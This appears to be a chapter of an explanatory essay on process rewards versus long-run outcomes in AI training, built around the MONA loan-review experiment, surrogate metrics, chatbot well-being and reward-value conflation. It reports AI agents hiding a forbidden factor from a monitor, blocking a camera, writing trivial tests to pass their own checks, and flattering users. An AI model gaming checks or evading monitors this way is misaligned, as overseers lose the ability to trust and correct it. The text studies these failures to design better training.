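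## A loan reviewer told to ignore nationality: a process rule that costs reward

Checking a shopping assistant's answer against the table of features gives feedback on the process. Developers can give such feedback at every step while also training on results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained this way still follows a process rule when breaking it earns more reward.

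The researchers wanted a loan reviewer to ignore nationality. The reviewer was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It read an application for a $5,000 loan and summarized the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary. A separate copy of the model, which didn't change during training, monitored the summaries and subtracted up to 1 point for mentioning or alluding to nationality. The prompts never mentioned nationality, so this penalty was the only way the researchers told the agent about the rule. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the correct answer on file and lost 1 point if it didn't.

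The researchers generated the applications so that breaking the rule would pay. They marked applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of these answers at random. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore matches the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality matches it every time. A reviewer who considers only cash flow can average at most

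$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

points per decision, while one who considers nationality can average 1.

### Clean summaries and biased decisions

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's average score rose well above 0.4, which should have been impossible without using nationality. Yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 points. The researchers then changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The agent's score fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. The information had reached the decision through summaries that the monitor rated as clean.

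Farquhar and colleagues think the agent probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The agent still didn't mention it, and its decisions still depended on it.

As with the killing that prevents five others, the record clearly favours the forbidden act. More decisions would only give the agent more evidence that nationality predicts the answer.

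Feedback on separate steps has mostly served a different purpose. Farquhar and colleagues trace it to Uesato and colleagues' 2022 work on maths word problems and to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). In this approach, called process supervision, an evaluator scores each step as well as, or instead of, the final answer. If training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high final score. This is usually harmless in a maths problem, because correct steps tend to lead to correct answers.

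*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that rewards for steps preserve the best result when whatever earns the most total process reward is also best for the final outcome. This condition makes sense if the steps matter only as a means to the outcome. But the loan reviewer scores highest on outcomes by using nationality, so process rewards that met the condition would teach it to do so. Feedback that enforces the rule against using nationality has to violate the condition and give up some outcome reward.

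The monitor could have done this if it had worked. Suppose it caught the agent using nationality with probability $d$ and subtracted a full point each time. Using nationality would then earn $1 - d$ on average, which is less than 0.4 only if $d$ is above 0.6. In the experiment, $d$ was close to zero.

### Optimizing one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward:

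$$\arg\max_{a} \left( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \right)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one and $v(s')$ is the total reward from then on. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

$$\arg\max_{a} \left( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, must judge the action without observing its results, so approval is a form of foresight feedback. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer understands the purpose of each step.

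In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same scores and used the monitor's penalty as approval of the summary. The methods differed only in whether the score for the decision also counted towards the summary. The table below compares two summaries that pass the monitor.

| | Neutral summary | Summary that gives nationality away |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's penalty | 0 | 0 |
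| Best average score for the decision | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total for the summary, ordinary training | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total for the summary, MONA | 0 | 0 |

The agent trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality on the applications made no real difference to its score.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could control directly to raise its score. They drew a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward. With MONA, it includes only the state that the action immediately produces and the rewards for that step. The agent therefore gains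 nothing from influencing the loan decision while it writes the summary, but it can still gain by getting the overseer to approve of a bad summary.

The two zeros in the table's last row show a weakness in MONA. It gives the agent no reason to reveal nationality, but it also doesn't discourage this when the monitor can't detect it. If the agent's summaries had revealed nationality from the start, training would not have pushed the agent to change them, and the agent would have earned points in the second step for using the clue.

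In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, Filan (2025) raised a similar worry about another experiment in the paper, in which the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test was a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on tests the researchers had withheld.

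Filan asked why an agent trained with MONA would avoid writing trivial tests if they earned the same score as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model grading the tests was told to check whether they were correct, but probably also rated thorough ones higher. He expects that human overseers, similarly, may not work out why an agent is writing ten identical tests, but will find it odd and approve of it slightly less. That seems reasonable for tests, but an overseer who had never thought about discrimination might see nothing odd in a loan summary that hints at nationality, so enforcing the rule would still depend on what she had learned to care about.

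### A longer horizon in a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues studied the horizon directly in a simple computer world called Camera Dropbox. The agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid, earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

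Suppose the intended route takes 8 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The total rewards are then $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$ and $2 - 0.20 = 1.80$, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode should block the camera. An agent that counts only the next few steps gets no credit for the second box, so it has less reason to do so.

The results fit this explanation. The agent didn't learn to block the camera when it optimized one step at a time, and it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, a longer horizon became safe. But a very short horizon worked well only when the approval was good. As the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably.

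A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher score, let alone a worse violation. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem where looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91. The grid's reward is also wrong from the designers' point of view. If the second box subtracted a point instead of adding one, the agent would gain nothing by blocking the camera at any horizon. A defender of long-run effects can fairly blame the reward rather than the horizon, though the longer horizon here gave the agent more time to benefit from the mistake.

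### Approval that depends on results

Overseers can form their expectations in many ways. The most cautious overseer asks whether a step would help her if she had to finish the task herself. This excludes many good plans that she could recognize but not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she will often do better to estimate how useful the step would be if the agent continued, without seeing what it does next. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish and use its final reward as her approval, which would make MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

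Approval can also predict future reward too accurately. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the policy with the highest measured reward if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. They present this as evidence that short-sighted training can be competitive. In the loan task, however, that policy uses nationality, so an overseer who predicted scores perfectly and approved on that basis would bring the violation back. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that if approval reflects what a particular expert would earn from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. That expert could be someone who ignores nationality.

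An experiment confirmed the danger. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had that copy decide on the loan, and used the decision's score as approval of the summary. This meant that summaries were again rewarded for the decisions they led to. The agent's decisions soon went back to depending on nationality, although training still optimized one step at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy averages 0.3 points after reading a neutral summary and 0.6 after reading one that reveals nationality. The approval then favours the second summary by 0.3 points.

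A prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders noticed that a summary gave nationality away, they would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve of the summary without knowing why they were so confident. Filan pointed out that the trouble comes when an overseer can predict the good result but not how the agent will get it. She would have no reason to approve of the plan if she couldn't predict the result, and she would object if she understood the method.

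### Foresight against hindsight

Liang and colleagues used hindsight feedback for shopping assistants. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly disagree with using it to train future AI systems more capable than people. They think it would be safer to use foresight and deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as giving evaluators better tools for checking them.

The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. A single-step reward hack is one unwanted action that earns a high score, such as telling users what they want to hear. A multi-step hack takes two or more actions, none of which would earn the high score alone.

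Falsely telling a customer that a television is 8K is a single-step hack. MONA would reward this lie because approval would depend on what the customer expects from the purchase. Liang and colleagues are right that hindsight helps here.

In the loan case, an evaluator who waits for the result learns only that the decision matched the answer on file. She then rates the summary more highly, even though the agent used nationality. So Farquhar and colleagues are right that judging early steps by later success can reward a plan the evaluator doesn't understand. Lindner told Filan that he worries much more about multi-step hacks in future systems, because a longer plan can do more damage and lead to situations people no longer know how to judge.

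The number of steps doesn't explain everything, though. In both experiments, a simulated reader acted on what the agent wrote, by buying a television or deciding on a loan. Hindsight worked for the television because the score counted whether it met the customer's needs, but failed for the loan because the score left out the rule about nationality. The lie that gets a customer to buy the cheaper of two suitable televisions takes only one step, and hindsight would reward it too.

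Designers also choose what counts as a step. If they treated the summary and the decision as a single step, MONA would optimize the combined score, and the agent could again raise its score by using nationality. To check that the two steps worked together, the researchers gave the agent's summaries from ordinary training to a fixed model. Early in training, the fixed model did nearly as well as the agent. Later the agent did better, which suggests that its decisions had adapted to its own summaries.

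Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. For a shopping assistant, that could be a single answer.

### What MONA costs

The loan reviewer loses up to 0.6 points per application by following the rule, and its designers want it to follow the rule anyway. But MONA can also prevent an agent from learning strategies its designers would welcome. The usual example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move might be a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer might not have approved of it in time.

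Filan doubted that this was the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner thought it could go quite far, since people can often recognize good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. He said this happens to him when he reads students' research proposals.

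Because MONA might reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor's score in ordinary long-horizon training unless developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

Noticing and correcting the problem now looks less reliable. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, and they sometimes ignore instructions not to. This strengthens the case for better training methods, though not always for MONA. An agent may need only one step to write the expected test answers directly into its program, and MONA isn't designed to prevent one-step cheating.

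Later evidence about the method is limited. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the small grid and replaced exact approval with approval from two trained classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, the other estimated the probability that it was cheating, and approval was the difference between the two.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
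|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third comes from a new run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent in that run may have avoided cheating just because it hadn't learned much. Most of Heath's new tests also used only one random starting point.

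The design also raises a difficulty for process values, because somebody has to label examples of cheating to train the classifier, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when overseers can't recognize cheating. Heath did not repeat the loan experiment, so we don't know whether learned approval would protect the rule to ignore nationality.

### Could the reward include the costs of discrimination?

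Defenders of the long-run reply can object that the loan experiment didn't test it. The agent earned points for agreeing with answers that the researchers had deliberately biased. Real discrimination does wide social harm, because people who can't borrow don't start businesses or repair their homes, and others like them stop applying. On this view, a reward that included these harms would teach the agent to ignore nationality.

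That may explain much of what is wrong with discrimination. But the costs affect training only if the reward includes them and they are large enough. Using nationality gains the agent up to 0.6 points per application, so if the social costs were 0.5 points on the same scale, the agent would still do better by discriminating.

The harm is also hard to attribute to one lender. Suppose a lender's discrimination prevents two new businesses a year in its town, where the number of new businesses normally varies by about 30 from year to year. Even if we knew exactly how many to expect without discrimination, it would take about 900 years of records for the effect to reach twice the statistical error. Comparing many towns would be faster, but somebody would have to collect this information, because a lender records whether its borrowers repaid, not what happened to the people it refused.

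A long record can make discrimination look justified. If lenders refused English applicants for decades, those applicants might now have less savings and miss more payments. A system trained on repayments would learn to refuse them, partly because of the damage earlier refusals had done. A complete account of the harm would include that damage, but the agent can't undo it by approving one loan. The lender also loses money if the borrower can't repay.

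Developers could instead turn the researchers' check into a penalty. For each application, they would change only the nationality, run the agent again, and subtract $c$ points if its decision changed. Using nationality would then earn at most $1 - c$, so following the rule would score higher if $c$ was above 0.6. Unlike the monitor, this check doesn't require anyone to spot a clue in the summary. It could still miss an agent that relied on something closely linked to nationality, such as an address. Developers would also have to know beforehand which characteristics to change.

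The penalty is based on what influenced a decision, so it teaches the process value directly. A defender of the long-run reply could still set the size of the penalty by estimating the social harm of discrimination. If she estimated that harm at 0.5 points, the agent would keep using nationality. Someone who thinks discrimination wrongs the applicant, regardless of its effects on the town, would have a reason to set the penalty higher.

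## A chatbot judged months later: measuring long-run effects

A company whose chatbot advises people about their relationships rarely learns how things turned out, whereas a lender finds out whether a borrower repaid. Suppose a woman keeps asking a chatbot why the man she is seeing takes days to answer her messages. It tells her he is probably just busy, although what she has described suggests he is losing interest. She feels better each time and rates every answer highly. Six months later, she wishes she had accepted in the first week that he was losing interest.

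Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a similar case to criticize training on ratings of single replies. One such reply may do no harm, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply will capture that delay. They cite one study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve, and another in which flattering models made people more dependent on them.

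They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later about regret or progress towards their goals, and researchers could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. This is close to the recommendation in the long-run reply.

### Training on a late result

The easiest option that Anderson and colleagues propose is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as comforting the user without endorsing her view of the situation. Evaluators can check for these features immediately, but researchers first have to show that they predict what happens later. A more demanding option is to train a second model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as rewards along the way. The most demanding is to wait, then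 prefer whole histories that ended with less regret.

Rewards based on predictions arrive earlier but don't change the goal. Suppose the second model starts by predicting that the woman's life satisfaction in six months will be 5 out of 10. After each of three replies it predicts 7, then 6, then 8, and 8 turns out to be right. If each reply earns the change in the prediction, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to 3, the difference between 5 and 8. The total therefore depends only on the final score, and a lie that doesn't change that score doesn't reduce the total. Anderson and colleagues accept that developers have to specify the goal separately. They list truthfulness as a separate target and want explicit limits on manipulation, so they don't rely on well-being scores alone to teach honesty.

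### What companies measure now

Platforms already train on long-run results of a kind. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, tries to improve retention, meaning that users come back and stay active. These returns are infrequent, come late and are hard to trace to a particular recommendation, so the team looked for behaviour during a visit that predicted them.

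It studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, but skimming many pictures often didn't once the team allowed for how much each person had seen. When the team rewarded recommendations that led to deeper exploration, weekly users rose by about 0.1%.

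Other companies use short horizons too. In *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising on a short-video platform, "long-term" means within seven days. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each new model for a week, measuring, roughly, how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch improved on the existing one.

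The Meta team also trained models to predict individual signals, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It found four problems with using these predictions directly as rewards:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the predictor favours flattery.
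- Approval is more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so the predictor can score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

Nie and colleagues used two of the predictors only to help select example answers for training, because they thought a system could exploit these signals without giving better replies. Whether more engagement was good for the users is a separate question.

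### Coming back and being better off

People go back to a dentist who treated them well, and a long record of visits can expose bad service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collected examples through a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people searched more to finish the same task but gradually came back less often. When Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications, people spent less time there at first and more after a year. But most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

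People may also return because their problem hasn't gone away. Suppose an honest answer leads the woman to ask the man what he wants, and she needs the chatbot only three more times. If it reassures her instead, she comes back twice a week for six months, or about 50 times. A system rewarded for each visit would learn to reassure her, and it would earn more reward the longer she stayed worried.

### Predicting six months from one week

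Training on well-being instead requires waiting for the results. Nie and colleagues released eight models in about nine months, so by the time a six-month result arrived, the company would have already replaced the model several times. Simulating the result, as Liang and colleagues did for purchases, avoids the wait, but the simulator would need to predict how months of reassurance affect someone.

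Economists often use surrogates, which are early results that stand in for late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates using two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and shows who got a treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The second shows early and late results for other people, but not who got the treatment. From the second set, researchers estimate the surrogate index:

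$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The index is the expected late result $Y$ for someone with early results $s$ and background $x$. In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-run effect is the average index among people who got the treatment minus the average among those who didn't. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using data from only the first six quarters, they estimated the programme's effects over nine years quite closely.

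The method needs a fair comparison in the experiment, and the link between early and late results has to be the same in both sets of data. It also needs an assumption called surrogacy. Once we know someone's early results and background, learning whether they got the treatment $W$ must tell us nothing more about the late result:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

The two data sets can't test this assumption, because neither contains both the treatment and the late result.

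Suppose that among past users, each extra point of calm after a week went with half a point more life satisfaction after six months, mostly because the calmer users had dealt with their problem. The chatbot's reassurance makes the woman two points calmer, so the index predicts a gain of one point. But she is calm only because she believes the man is busy, and after six months she is a point worse off. Another woman who was equally calm after an honest talk with her partner would be doing better. Surrogacy fails here because life satisfaction after six months depends on how a user became calm as well as on how calm she was.

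Training can break the assumption even if it held before. A system rewarded for early results may find ways to improve them that nobody was using when the past data were collected. In one workshop participant's example, activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60, but a company that starts sending notifications every seven days can raise the first without raising the second. Meta's twelfth model showed a similar problem. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, a higher rate than for successful releases, yet use of the characters fell by 2.9%.

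The link in the past data may also never have been causal. People with more free time, for example, might both chat more in their first week and stay longer. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring hidden causes like this can lead a company to favour a change that raises early engagement but lowers retention.

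Surrogates can still work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave nearly the same estimate as 18-month revenue once the first month had passed, while optimizing early revenue directly did no detectably better than existing practice. But a chatbot can write almost anything, so training has many more ways to raise an index without improving the outcome it predicts. The chatbot also keeps talking to the woman after the first week, so its later replies can affect her in ways the early results don't capture. Sigerson and colleagues say that any permanent change to a service violates the usual surrogacy assumptions for this reason, and that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

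### How many people a six-month test needs

In the simplest experiment, half the users would get a chatbot that tells comforting lies and half would get an honest one. Researchers would then compare their well-being after six months. Let $d$ be the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

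$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Fall in well-being (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.002 | 3,920,000 |

A fall of 0.02 standard deviations is small but could still matter. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, that fall is the average change if 2 people in every 100 each lost 2 points.

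Many participants will also drop out. If only 40% answered the final questionnaire, each group would have to start with 98,000 people. If those who did worst were the least likely to answer, recruiting more people wouldn't correct the bias. The answers could also mislead if the chatbot had changed what people wanted, as it did with Bob.

Anderson and colleagues agree that long-run effects are difficult to measure, and want companies to collect as little information as possible, only from people who opt in. If a critic concludes that such measurements are too noisy and intrusive to train on, their reply is that companies already train on engagement without checking how it affects people's lives in the long run.

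A large company could probably find enough participants, but it would have to lie to half of them for six months about things that matter to them. If it asked for their consent first, they would know the chatbot might be lying and would probably believe it less, which would change the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### One lie among many conversations

Even a successful experiment would show only which chatbot was better for people, not which lie harmed them. Suppose the woman has 50 conversations with 20 replies each, and one of the replies is a lie. Her well-being score after six months is a single number for all 1,000 replies, and it also reflects her job, her health and how the man behaves. If half the users heard the lie and it lowered their well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, the lie would explain about 0.01% of the variation in scores. Without a very large number of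 users, training would mostly reinforce replies that happened to go to people who scored well for other reasons.

Developers could randomize many kinds of lie at once, giving each user a different mixture. The same 78,400 people could then take part in every comparison, if the effect of each lie didn't depend on the others. But lies often depend on each other. A chatbot that says in March that the man is busy may need another lie in April to explain why he still hasn't called.

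The effect of a habit is much easier to measure than the effect of a single reply. Suppose a chatbot tells each user 100 lies, each lie lowers well-being by 0.002 standard deviations, and the effects add up to 0.2. A study would need 3.92 million people in each group to detect the effect of one lie, but only 392 to detect the effect of all 100. Developers could therefore have good evidence that a dishonest chatbot harms people without knowing which replies to penalize.

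### Consequences nobody can foresee

The effects of a reply continue past six months. If the chatbot tells the woman the truth, she may move to another city, meet someone else and have a child who would not otherwise have existed. That child's acts will have further effects, possibly for centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised our ignorance of such effects as an objection to consequentialism. As *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* summarizes it, we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what we do. If those consequences determine whether an act is right, we can hardly ever tell whether we acted rightly.

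Greaves (2016) replies in *Cluelessness* that much of this ignorance is harmless. Telling the truth might lead to a disaster through some chain of accidents, but so might lying, and we have no reason to think either disaster is more likely. If we treat them as equally likely, they cancel out in our expectations, and we can decide by the effects we can foresee. Luck similarly increases the number of people an experiment needs without favouring either group.

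She distinguishes these simple cases from complex ones, in which we have reasons to expect important effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. For example, honest chatbots might make people more realistic about their relationships, or drive them to competitors that flatter them. We can't assume these effects cancel out, and a larger six-month study wouldn't show which matters more over fifty years.

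*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a worse problem than Greaves thinks. Others think philosophers exaggerate the problem. In *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an online discussion, one commenter objected that similar arguments would make us clueless about our own self-interest, yet the commenter still wouldn't walk blindly into the road. That is a good answer when one foreseeable effect is as serious as being hit by a car, but it is less reassuring when the foreseeable effect is 0.02 standard deviations.

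### Does ignorance support a rule against lying?

If developers knew nothing about the effects of lies, they wouldn't know that honesty had better effects. Their ignorance would then give someone who values honesty only for its results no reason to forbid lying, though someone who thinks that lying wrongs the woman herself would still have a reason to forbid it.

A better argument for the rule is that developers may know that a habit of lying harms people but be unable to trace the harm to particular replies. They can then justify honesty by its long-run effects, but they have to teach it by scoring replies directly for honesty. Someone who judges honesty by its outcomes might want an exception for harmless lies, but identifying those lies could take a study with millions of participants.

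An evaluator can score a reply on the day the chatbot gives it, though this takes some judgement when nobody knows the truth. The evaluator can't tell whether the man is really busy, but can see that the woman's account of him suggests he isn't.

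## A therapist rewarded for each exercise: scoring means as if they were ends

A developer who scores each reply for honesty avoids a long wait for results. But if honesty matters only because of what it leads to, the developer is rewarding a means as if it were an end, and the system may earn the reward without ever producing the outcomes that make honesty valuable. This is the strongest warning that people who think process values are only instrumental can give developers who teach those values directly.

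Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Suppose one patient keeps going back to check that he has locked his front door. Human therapists often use exposure therapy, in which they prompt the worrying thought and ask the patient not to check, for a minute at first and later for much longer. The developers train the AI therapist on people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions. People prefer transcripts in which the patient manages to wait, so the learned reward includes points for a one-minute wait. Once the patient is cured, he stops doing the exercises and the AI gets no more reward from him. It can get more reward by giving him one-minute exercises for years.

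Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward gave it points for being on the ladder. Handwritten rewards can have the same fault. A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same ones, and never finished a lap.

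### Reward and value

The mistake is to confuse reward with value. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) explains the difference with chess. A player wants to protect her queen only because it helps her win. The correct reward is therefore 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A position in which she is a queen ahead has a reward of 0 but a high value, because value counts the rewards that are likely to follow.

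Let $r$ be the true reward, $V_*$ the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible from there, and $\hat{r}$ the proxy, meaning the reward that developers actually use. According to Marklund and colleagues, the proxy conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the scores. The degree of conflation is $\beta$, so at $\beta = 1$ the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

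Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that even a little conflation of means and ends can be disastrous, even though it gives the agent points for being in states that people are glad to see. We can think of the states as a therapist waiting for a new patient, doing exercises with the patient and curing the patient. Waiting earns 0 points per step, and a patient arrives with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Exercises earn −1 point per step, and the therapist can either continue them or move on to the cure. The cure earns $M$ points, after which the therapist waits again.

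Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A therapist that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step on exercises and one on the cure. Its average reward per step is

$$\frac{100 \times 0 - 1 + 100}{102} \approx 0.97$$

which is the best it can do. Now suppose the developers score exercises at $M/20 = 5$ points instead of −1 and get the other two states right.

| Policy | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
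|---|---|---|
| Move on to the cure | 0.97 | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Continue the exercises forever | −1 | 5 |

The therapist continues the exercises forever because it can earn five points for them at every step, whereas it can earn the 100 points only about once in 102 steps. This gives it the worst possible true average. Any score above about 0.99 for the exercises would have the same effect, according to the formulas in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

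This takes little conflation. A therapist that starts with exercises earns 99 points over the next two steps, compared with 1.94 in two average steps, so the exercises have a value about 97 points higher than waiting. Mixing just over 2% of the value into the reward is enough to raise the score for exercises from −1 to 0.99.

In this example, the agent is so sensitive because it can't often return to the state with the highest reward and can easily remain in a state that leads there but earns less than average. If a new patient arrived after one step instead of 100, moving on would average 35 points of proxy reward, and the 5 points for exercises would do no harm.

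### What people's choices reveal

Developers can make this mistake without deciding to reward the means. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream, but if she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often.

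The usual way of learning from comparisons assumes that people choose between two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. In Van Roy's example, a robot earns a reward only by reaching some treasure. People will prefer a clip in which it moves towards the treasure to one in which it moves away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. To explain that choice by rewards within the clips, the learner has to assign a reward to getting closer.

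Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state, their choices depend on reward plus later value, and the comparisons link all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, exercises score about 97 points more than waiting, and the cure scores about 99 more. If waiting scores 0, continuing the exercises earns 97 points per step, compared with about 1.9 for moving on. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the therapist gets stuck whenever a cure is worth more than about 1.01 points.

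The therapist's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it considered only the next step, it would choose the cure, because 99 is more than 97. If it looked two steps ahead, it would put off the cure, because doing another exercise first and then curing the patient would earn 196 points. At the next step, it would put off the cure again for the same reason. MONA's foresight approval also reflects what an overseer expects to happen later, but it avoids this problem because the agent doesn't add up approval over later steps.

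A reward model can score means as ends even when expectations about the future play no part. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a simulated grid where an agent waters tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato square. The comparisons were generated from the true reward of whole episodes, so nobody's expectations influenced the choices. Yet after 1,800 comparisons, a standard method had learned to give points for every entry into a tomato square, and its agent stayed in one square. In many of the pairs it had learned from, the episode with more visits to tomato squares was also the better one.

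An assistant could learn the wrong lesson about consent in the same way. If evaluators always prefer conversations in which it asks permission to those in which it doesn't, it may learn that every request for permission earns points. The evaluators could correct this by comparing conversations that contain one request with conversations that contain twenty, but they would have to think of doing so.

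Van Roy describes a more general remedy, modeling people's choices as depending on both reward and value and learning the two separately. This should help, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate them perfectly, and in the three-state example leaving 3% of the value in the reward would still be too much. That example is deliberately extreme, and they admit that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation, so we don't know how often conflation causes failures this severe.

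### A bonus for each request

Suppose the therapist should ask the patient's permission before each of the ten exercises in a full course. If it asks every time, patients improve by 50 points on average. It could also send a message such as "Are you sure you locked the door?" without saying that this is an exercise. Patients would then do some exercises they would have refused. Suppose their average improvement would be 55 points, after subtracting any harm from lost trust. A therapist that keeps asking permission and never starts an exercise achieves nothing, but it has time for 200 requests.

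To add feedback about consent, the developers could give 1 point for each request for consent, subtract 1 point for each exercise without permission, forbid such exercises altogether, or use a method called potential-based shaping. The total scores below use these invented numbers.

| Feedback | Asks before each exercise | Only asks | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement alone | 50 | 0 | 55 |
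| Bonus for each request | 60 | 200 | 55 |
| Penalty for each exercise without permission | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Ban on exercises without permission | 50 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Potential-based shaping | 50 | 0 | 55 |

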